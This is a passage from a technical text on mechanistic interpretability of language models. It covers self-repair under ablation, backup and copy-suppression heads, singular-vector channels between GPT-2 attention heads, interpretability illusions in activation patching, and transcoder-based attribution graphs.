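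At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLPs lowering the score less, and hardly any came from other modules taking over.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But self-repair also occurs in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout, so it can't depend on dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggested that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would have an effect similar to dropout, but they had no evidence for this.

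Rushing and Nanda ablated each head of Pythia-1B individually on a million tokens of the model's training data, and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied from token to token, even for the same head. It ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's original contribution, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. They doubted that any single mechanism could explain this.

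The repair is usually incomplete, which helps circuit searches. If a head adds 1 to the score and later modules restore 0.7 when it is removed, the score still falls by 0.3, which may be enough to notice. A search is more likely to miss modules of moderate importance, whose measured effect can fall below its threshold, and modules used in narrow tasks like name picking, where the repair can be almost complete.

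### Where the compensation comes from

Some of it requires no response from any other module. Before computing the final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. An ablated head usually pointed in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller, and the division then amplifies what is left. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after the ablation of a head in the last layer, with no other module responding, then

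$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a correct token has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5 directly, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then removing the head changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in size therefore makes up for 0.19 of the 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

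A few neurons can also account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head repaired at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. Many of these neurons opposed the head's contribution in the intact model and opposed it less once the head was removed. The neurons that compensated varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens.

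Attention heads can work in the same way. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name. After "All's fair in love and", earlier modules predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

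The head seems to make the model's predictions worse on the name task, but it improves them on ordinary text, where the model would otherwise often wrongly predict a word that has just appeared. An explanation based on the name task alone would have misidentified the head's role.

The weights support the broader description. For 95.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the QK matrix matches a prediction of the token most strongly to an earlier occurrence of the same token. For 84.7%, the attended token's own score is among the ten that the OV matrix lowers most. When the researchers removed everything from the head's output except copy suppression, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text.

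This explains part of the self-repair in the name task. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and lower its score less. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

McDougall and colleagues multiplied the name movers' OV matrices with the QK matrices of later heads and found that when the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it. Both responses are cases of query composition. It is still unclear exactly what the backup heads read, because removing the direction that represents the name from the name movers' output hardly changed how most backup heads responded.

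Rushing and Nanda propose more generally that several heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it also writes a signal that the job is done. Some of their evidence fits this hypothesis. The backup heads move names on other texts even when no heads are removed, and they start moving names in the name task when given the stream that the name movers normally read. But other heads did not seem to take over for previous-token and induction heads in this way, so the hypothesis probably applies only to some tasks.

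### Removing modules together

The obvious remedy is to ablate modules jointly, but the combinations multiply quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. (A later section describes an adversarial way of choosing which parameter subcomponents to ablate together.)

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, reduce the search by starting from a set $S$ of modules already known to matter. They rank every other module $u$ by how much its effect grows when $S$ is missing:

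$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ after } S) - \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ alone})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the model's output changes. In the example with modules A and B, let $S$ contain only A. If either module alone is enough, B's growth is 100 − 0 = 100. If both are needed, it is 0 − 100 = −100, because B has no effect once A is removed. An irrelevant module has a growth of 0.

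On the sentences tested, removing the three name movers lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backup heads were already contributing in the intact model, so "backup" describes only part of what they do. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

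Given a random pair of one backup head and one other head, the method ranked the backup head higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check whether the amount of damage explained this result, the researchers removed other groups of three heads whose removal did about as much damage. The figure fell to 40%, no better than chance.

They also removed the name movers while freezing other heads at their normal outputs, so those heads could not compensate. Freezing the eight known backup heads lowered the logit difference by 0.57, and freezing the eight heads their method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, so the original list of backups may be incomplete.

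The evidence from other models is more limited. Adding the method's chosen induction heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads in eight models from six families, but better than adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight. Across several tasks in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between growth and directly measured repair averaged only 0.12.

A second approach needs no known set. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) searches for a circuit twice, once with corrupting patches and once with restoring patches. It classifies connections that only the corrupting search finds as AND, those that only the restoring search finds as OR, and those that both find as additive, meaning that each contributes separately.

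They checked this classification on the name task by removing one or two connections into the same module. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect. Removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. OR connections came almost entirely from heads with the same role in the circuit, while AND connections usually came from heads with different roles.

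As the last section described, redundant routes can make ACDC find different circuits from one run to the next, and OR connections are routes of this kind. Attribution patching does worse because it estimates each connection's effect separately and can miss every redundant route. Adding the restoring search made the circuits more similar across runs, and removing these circuits damaged the model more than removing those found without the search.

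The labels are still approximate. If one search returns a much larger circuit than the other, additive connections can be mislabeled as AND or OR, so Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits about equal in size. The combined circuits were no more faithful than ordinary ones, and the researchers describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

### Whether ablation creates the effect

Ablation can put a model into a state that no text would produce and that training did not prepare it for, so its response may be little evidence of how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda raise this objection to their own research on self-repair. They first assumed that models learn self-repair, but the part due to rescaling is a by-product of arithmetic, and other parts might be too. They recommend either avoiding ablation to zero, which changes the size of the stream most, or freezing the rescaling during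 the experiment.

Gong and colleagues tried the second precaution. With the rescaling frozen, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, while other heads lost most of theirs. The method then ranked backup heads above others 98% of the time. Rescaling therefore contributes to self-repair, but it isn't what makes the backup heads respond.

Something similar to self-repair also occurs without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. The pattern was absent early in training and grew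 stronger as training went on.

To test whether a layer was responding to the one before it, the researchers changed the strength of the earlier layer's contribution. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more, while removing it often made the next layer write in the direction of the missing contribution, as in self-repair. This suggests that at least some compensation comes from a relationship between layers that is active on ordinary text. That relationship can't explain all compensation, because GPT-2 has backup heads but lacks this pattern between neighbouring layers.

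Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that the compensating modules don't switch to a new role at all. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge as true or false, each paired with a statement of the opposite kind that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers moved their activations in steps from the normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through the midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to the value on the paired statement ($\lambda = -1$). They then measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the correct verdict, and found that it followed a straight line:

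$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Suppose that $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.5. The unit's contribution is −0.5 in the normal run, 1 at the midpoint and 2.5 at the far end. The unit responds to the earlier neuron with the same slope throughout, but someone who saw only the first and last values might conclude that it had stopped opposing the answer and started compensating for the earlier neuron.

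Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as in the example. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two values between them fairly well. Slopes tended to be steeper where the weights make the earlier neuron write along a direction closer to the one the later unit reads along (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model). In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test followed a line, all with negative slopes.

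This is good evidence against treating self-repair as purely an artefact, because the line holds across activations the neuron takes on real inputs. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases the researchers checked. But the four larger models did only one task, with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose the later units because their weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small didn't fit, so some modules may respond less regularly.

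The same scale shows why ablating to zero can be misleading. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, the midpoint is 4, which carries no information about which statement the model was given. Setting the neuron to 0 corresponds to $\lambda = -4$, four times as far from the midpoint as the activation on the false statement. The ablation is meant to remove the signal, but it reverses and exaggerates it. The $\lambda$ that corresponds to zero activation also differs between pairs of statements, which may be one reason measurements of self-repair vary so much.

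## Low-dimensional channels between GPT-2's attention heads

Looking for links in the weights doesn't require running the model, so it avoids the distortions that ablation can cause. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick used this approach in *Talking Heads* to study GPT-2 small's circuit for picking a name, where earlier patching had shown which heads affect which others. The composition score had not separated those pairs of heads from random pairs, but it worked much better once the researchers split each head into simpler pieces. Some links depended mainly on one or two of these pieces.

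### Splitting a head into rank-one pieces

The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one direction:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Piece $i$ takes the dot product of the input with $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along $u_i$. The reading directions $v_i$ all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the writing directions $u_i$. By convention, the piece with the largest singular value comes first.

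For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece adds the two input numbers and writes three times their sum to the first output dimension. The second piece subtracts one input number from the other and writes the difference to the second output dimension. The singular values of the two pieces are $3\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.24 and 1.41.

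Suppose this is the OV matrix of an early head, and a later head reads only the second dimension. The composition score between the two heads is 0.32, less than half the 0.71 expected from random two-by-two matrices. But if we score the matrix's two pieces separately, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, the highest possible score. The ordinary score is low because the heads are connected only through the weaker piece.

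The same thing can happen in a matrix of any size. If $c$ is the whole head's score and $c_i$ is the score of piece $i$, then

$$c^2 = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2\, c_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The ordinary score is therefore a kind of average in which strong pieces count most. In GPT-2 small, where each OV or QK matrix has 64 pieces, a link through one of the weaker ones is especially easy to miss. (*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also discusses how the score depends on the scaling of different directions, and compares the subspaces that heads use instead.)

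### The pieces that carry the inhibition signal

In the name circuit, S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Merullo and colleagues scored each piece of these heads' OV matrices against the QK matrix of name mover 9.9. Piece 2 of head 8.6 (counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces. Each of the other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant piece. Duplicate-token head 3.0 connects to the S-inhibition heads by value composition, mainly through two pieces.

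The method did not work for key composition. When the researchers compared previous-token head 4.11 with induction head 5.5, no piece stood out. This may be because the link has to carry more information. An S-inhibition head can steer a name mover by indicating which of two positions to avoid, whereas a previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before. In the A B C A example from the section on induction heads, the earlier head's OV matrix has three equally strong pieces, all equally well linked to the later head, so none would stand out either.

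To test whether the model depends on these links, the researchers deleted single pieces by setting their singular values to zero. They measured the effect with an inhibition score, head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the best-linked piece of an S-inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7 to 14%, although the effect was small for head 7.3. These effects are modest, but each edit removed only one piece from one of four heads with the same function.

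Another test kept only one piece of each S-inhibition head and deleted the rest. The inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when the best-linked pieces were kept, and to 0.04 when the pieces with the largest singular values were kept. Explaining these heads by their strongest pieces would therefore miss almost everything that affects the name mover.

The researchers then replaced head 8.10's whole output with a multiple of the direction in which its best-linked piece writes. A positive multiple made head 9.9 avoid the name in one position, and a negative multiple the name in the other, whatever the names were. Doing the same with random heads or other pieces had no such effect. Wang and colleagues had already inferred from patching that the S-inhibition heads send a position signal. This experiment suggests that much of that signal is a single number whose sign determines which name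 head 9.9 avoids.

### Finding an item in a list

One number is enough to choose between two names, but choosing from a longer list takes more than one. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a laundry-list task, in which a prompt names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing object. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small did worse as the lists grew, and it tended to choose the last object whether or not that was right.

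With three or more objects, no single piece could direct head 9.9 to each of them. Changing one piece mostly moved the head's attention between the first and last objects and skipped those in the middle. The researchers therefore varied three pieces from the S-inhibition heads together. They tried all 9,261 combinations of 21 values per piece and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most.

The three values formed a space with a separate region for each place in the list. The first and last objects had their own regions, and each added object took up a wedge between them. At about nine or ten objects, the wedges became very small and started to break up. This structure comes from several heads acting on the same later head, so explaining any one of their pieces alone would not reveal it.

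Setting the three pieces by hand to a point in the correct object's region raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. On eight-object lists, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieves on four-object lists. This shows that the channel affects the model's answers and not just one head's attention. This intervention isn't a practical way to improve the model, because choosing the point requires knowing where the answer is in the list.

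Merullo and colleagues attribute the failures on long lists partly to crowding in this space. The intervention helps less on longer lists, which fits this explanation. But crowding can't explain why the model gets 36% of three-object lists wrong, even though such short lists leave plenty of room. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to represent the space but often fails to reach the right point in it. Larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, also get worse as lists grow, though more slowly. It is not yet known whether they use the same mechanism.

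### Effects that patching creates

If changing a direction changes the output, it is tempting to conclude that the model normally uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can be an illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x) \qquad\qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

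The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output. With an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). If we then patch in the value from an input of 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units, their sum has to rise from 1 to 5. The patch divides the increase equally between them, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. Patching either of these units alone would have left the output at 1.

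To find such a case in GPT-2 small, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way. They trained one direction in the MLP of layer 8, which contributes little to the name circuit, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. They used a gradient to find a third, the direction to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive. The patches came from sentences with the first two names in the opposite order.

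Merullo and colleagues answered the concern about illusions by running the same kind of test on their S-inhibition pieces. In the table, a fall of 100% means the average preference for the correct name has disappeared.

| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Sentences where the model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
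| The same, without the part that later modules can't read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Gradient direction in the stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| S-inhibition pieces (*Talking Heads*) | 97.5% | 35% |

Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the model's preference, even though patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores, like the first unit in the small network. The effect of patching the direction in the residual stream did not depend on such a part, and the S-inhibition heads write along that direction. Makelov and colleagues consider patches to the stream less prone to the illusion because every module's output at a position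 has to pass through the stream.

Merullo and colleagues compared their 97.5% and 35% with a baseline of −8% and 0%, but those baseline figures are for the whole MLP. The illusory direction itself reached 46.7% and 4.2%. The S-inhibition pieces still had a much larger effect, but a large effect alone doesn't rule out an illusion. Better evidence is that the researchers took the pieces from the weights instead of training them to change the answer. The S-inhibition heads write along these directions, and the name mover's QK matrix reads strongly along them. The illusory direction instead combines a part that varies with the input but has no effect with a part that could have an effect but hardly varies.

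Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that such directions are real facts about how networks represent information. They also regard an accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that accuracy is too strict a measure, since several modules contribute to the same signal and three modules with this much effect would reliably change the answer.

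Wu and colleagues also object that the small network's third unit, the supposedly genuine one, would fail the test for illusions. After they remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8. This result depends on leaving the shortened direction at less than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5 again, but the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because in a network with one output only one direction can remain after the removal. The example therefore illustrates how the illusion works but can't show whether the test detects it.

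In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a simpler check, which is to compare a direction's effect with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. If a small change in the activation has a roughly linear effect on the output, the effects of the separate parts add up to the effect of the whole:

$$\text{effect of the direction} + \text{effect of the rest} \approx \text{effect of the whole}$$

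A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the opposite way. For the MLP in the table, the rest would have to contribute about −55%. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that training often selects such directions because it rewards larger effects. In one model that judged film reviews, a trained direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole.

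By this standard, even the trained direction in the stream may overstate what the model does, because its 140.7% is higher than the 123.6% for the whole stream. The S-inhibition pieces don't have this excess.

### Beyond a known circuit

Merullo and colleagues knew from earlier research which heads to compare. To test how much they could find from the weights without that knowledge, they started from one S-inhibition piece and looked for high-scoring heads before and after it. Many heads from the name circuit scored high. They also searched for unknown inputs to name mover 9.9 and found that the piece most strongly linked to it belonged to head 8.3, which is not in the published circuit.

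The researchers could not tell from the weights what this link was for, so they had to run the model. Head 8.3 seemed to attend to words that would plausibly come next. For example, it should attend to an earlier "pork" after "I am eating" but not after "I am drinking". Likely nouns got about 35% of its attention and unlikely ones about 5%. Steering with the piece raised head 9.9's attention to the same words only from 9% to 12%, and not consistently.

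The method is also harder to apply to the many newer models that use rotary position embeddings. These models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so no single product of the weights gives the attention score for every pair of positions. Merullo and colleagues therefore could not calculate query or key composition for them. They did find that in Pythia-160M, which uses rotary embeddings, an S-inhibition head influenced a name mover mainly through one piece.

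It is also not obvious that singular vectors should correspond to anything meaningful, because they have to be at right angles to each other and a model's features do not. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines this question in a small model trained to store 20 features in ten dimensions. The model's attention head had to respond when one particular feature was in the query and another was in the key. The head's QK matrix developed one large singular value, and the singular vectors for that value lined up with the two features. The two features also moved until they were at right angles to all the others, which reduced interference.

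Nobody knows the true features of real models, so the same researchers tested whether only a few pieces contribute to any one attention score, as they should if singular vectors match features. In the heads that Pythia-160M uses for the name task, one to four of the 64 pieces were typically enough to account for the attention. This pattern emerged during training and disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values. The largest contributions often came from pieces with some of the smallest singular values, which fits the earlier finding that the strongest pieces of the S-inhibition heads carried little of the signal. The test supports using singular vectors as candidate features, but it doesn't show what any of them represents.

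In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used the decomposition to look inside modules. They trained a mask to switch off as many pieces of GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs as possible while preserving the model's output. On the name task, keeping about 9% of the pieces was enough for 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model. On the task of completing a year range, the reduced model's exact-match rate was only 33%.

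Ahmad, Joshi and Modi also found that name mover 9.6 has pieces with different roles. One separates names from words for actions, another responds to people and other named entities, and a third responds mainly to the first token of the text. "Name mover" describes only part of what this head does. But they analysed each matrix separately, so their masks don't show which pieces of different heads are linked. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) connects each head's QK and OV matrices. In this account, information passes between two tokens when they match a pair of directions in the QK matrix and the token being read also matches a direction in the OV matrix.

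*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces links between heads on individual prompts. Its method, ACC++, starts from a head that attends strongly to some token. For each pair of an earlier module and a singular direction of the head's QK matrix, it estimates how much the pair contributes to that attention. It then removes the largest contributions until the attention falls below a threshold, and the removed contributions become the links in the circuit. The method repeats this process for the earlier heads. It needs activations from only one ordinary run of the model. ACC++ handles rotary embeddings by applying the rotations to the token vectors, which leaves one fixed QK matrix per head.

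On the name task in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had 154 links on average, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method. Most signals used only one singular direction, so the narrow channels in *Talking Heads* don't seem to be limited to the few heads that paper studied.

The circuits also depended on the order of the names, and name mover 9.9 received markedly different signals in the two orders. When the correct name came second, the automatic description of the main signal was "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the descriptions were vaguer. Franco, Rohr and colleagues interpret this as two mechanisms that use the same head. But the two sets of signals pointed in partly opposite directions, which we would also expect if a single position signal changed sign, so the difference may be smaller than the descriptions suggest.

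In a multilingual model, the name circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese shared many heads but often used different signals. A list of heads and connections would not have shown this difference.

The descriptions of the signals are less well supported than the links. With a language model as judge, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small counted as interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A signal counted as interpretable if its description fitted its top-activating texts significantly more often than random texts, which is a fairly low bar. ACC++ can identify an MLP as the source of a signal that directs a head's attention, but it can't identify what caused the MLP to produce that signal.

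## Features told apart by what they connect to

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in Claude, the company's language model, that look alike when explained in isolation. Features A and B both respond to "green", mainly in computer code about colours, and almost all the words they directly make more likely are related to green. The prompt "What is the color of grass?" activates both at the same token, in similar middle layers. But the model still answered "Green" when the researchers inhibited feature A, and answered "Red" when they inhibited feature B.

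The later features that A and B connect to suggest why. Feature A leads to features for hex codes, the six-character strings that stand for colours in web pages and other software. Feature B leads to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model output "green".

If this explanation is right, feature A should matter when the answer is a hex code. The researchers asked the model "What is the hex value of green?" and inhibited feature A, which changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The hex prompt is better evidence than the grass prompt because the links gave reason to expect this result beforehand. The evidence still covers only one pair of features, and a fuller test would also inhibit feature B on the hex prompt.

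### Transcoders

To find such links, researchers have to trace how one feature influences another through the MLPs. Multiplying weight matrices together cannot capture this influence, because MLPs compute nonlinear functions.

A transcoder gets around this by replacing the MLP. It receives the same input and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more neurons than the MLP, and only a few are active at a time. These neurons serve as the features. For an MLP input $x$, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define the feature activations $z$ and the output as

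$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises differences from the MLP's output, and the second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. Each feature $i$ reads along its encoder vector $e_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and writes along its decoder vector $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$).

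With a transcoder in place of each MLP, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}}\;\underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

The fixed term is a virtual weight between the two features. If this weight is 0.5 and feature $i$ has an activation of 4, feature $i$ adds 2 to the input of feature $j$.

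Sparse autoencoders don't allow this split, because they describe the activations before and after an MLP but not the MLP itself, whose response to a small change depends on everything else in the input. Suppose patching on one text shows that a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a feature after the MLP. As Dunefsky and colleagues point out, we still wouldn't know whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether Polish surnames would fail to activate it on another text. The fixed terms between transcoder features help answer both questions.

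The same calculation works for tokens. The researchers multiplied the encoder vector of one feature in GPT-2 small's first layer by the vector of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Without running any text through the model, they could guess that the feature responds to Eastern European, especially Polish, surnames.

Transcoder features also seem about as easy to describe as sparse autoencoder features. The researchers looked at the texts that most strongly activated 50 random features of each kind, without knowing which kind they were looking at. They found a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the sparse autoencoder features.

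### Cross-layer transcoders

With a separate transcoder for each layer, many similar features can activate one another in sequence. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a path through seven features in a row that all stood for Copenhagen. They therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $a^{k}$ contains the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, the estimated MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

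$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

A single Copenhagen feature in layer 1 can then replace the whole chain. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 links with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a complete but not very accurate substitute for the original model. In an 18-layer model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers chose prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so this test is harder than ordinary text. Small errors in early layers affect the input to later layers and accumulate.

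To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the substitute. They add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the real MLP's output minus the transcoder's. They also hold the attention patterns and the rescaling of the stream at their values from the original run. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

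### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the corrected substitute produces its output on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. The link from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ sums the effects of all the direct routes between them, including routes through attention heads. A feature's incoming links add up to its input before the activation function. If three links have strengths of 3, 1.5 and −0.5, the input is 4. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended where it did, a gap that the next section takes up.

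Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A pruning step scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths and removes the weakest nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand, partly because individual features can be narrower than their labels suggest. When they collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve, although several seemed to mean "say 'during'".

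A plausible explanation of a single feature can put it at the wrong step in a circuit. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The researchers first took it for a feature for sums ending in 5, because such sums came next in the texts that activated it. The features for sums ending in 5 are a separate, later step, and they receive input from both the "6 + 9" feature and a "7 + 8" feature.

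On the prompt "36+59=", the graph has one set of paths for the answer's last digit and others for its approximate size. When the researchers tested this by pushing the features for the final 6 in the opposite direction, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. They warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The 8 could come from 9 + 9, but doing the same to the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

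### ERA and TWERA

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but the green features required a list of links that hold across many texts. One candidate is the virtual weight, which for a cross-layer transcoder is

$$V_{ij} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_i \le \ell < \ell_j} d_i^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_j$$

where $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the layers at which the two features read, and $d_i^{\,\ell}$ is what feature $i$ writes at layer $\ell$. Ranking links by this weight alone works badly. Among the strongest links of a feature for saying the name of a game, many led to features with no clear relation to games. With millions of features sharing one stream, two features can have a large virtual weight without ever being active together (a kind of interference weight, the subject of a later section).

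Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply the virtual weight by a measure of how the features are active together on real text. The expected residual attribution, or ERA, is

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\big]\;V_{ij}$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over many tokens of text, and $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The target-weighted version, TWERA, is

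$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\,a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\;V_{ij}$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted toward tokens where the target is strongly active. The researchers chose this weighting because a feature's weak activations often have little to do with its main meaning.

Take an invented example with four tokens, on which a "green" feature has activations of 2, 2, 0 and 0:

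| Target feature | Activations | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex codes | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unrelated | 0, 0, 0, 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The unrelated feature ranks first by virtual weight. For the hex feature, the fraction in TWERA is (3 × 2 + 1 × 2) / (3 + 1) = 2, so its TWERA is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The unrelated feature is never active together with the "green" feature, so both ERA and TWERA remove it. TWERA likewise removed many of the unrelated features from the list for saying the name of a game and kept the sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

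TWERA gives some links with tiny virtual weights high values just because the two features are often active together, so its ranking partly reflects correlation instead of connection. It also depends on the texts used to measure the activations, as Golimblevskaia and colleagues stress. The choice of texts can therefore distort an explanation based on links, as it distorted the explanation of BERT's neuron 221. Both formulas cover only direct links at a single token position, so they leave out anything that passes through an attention head.

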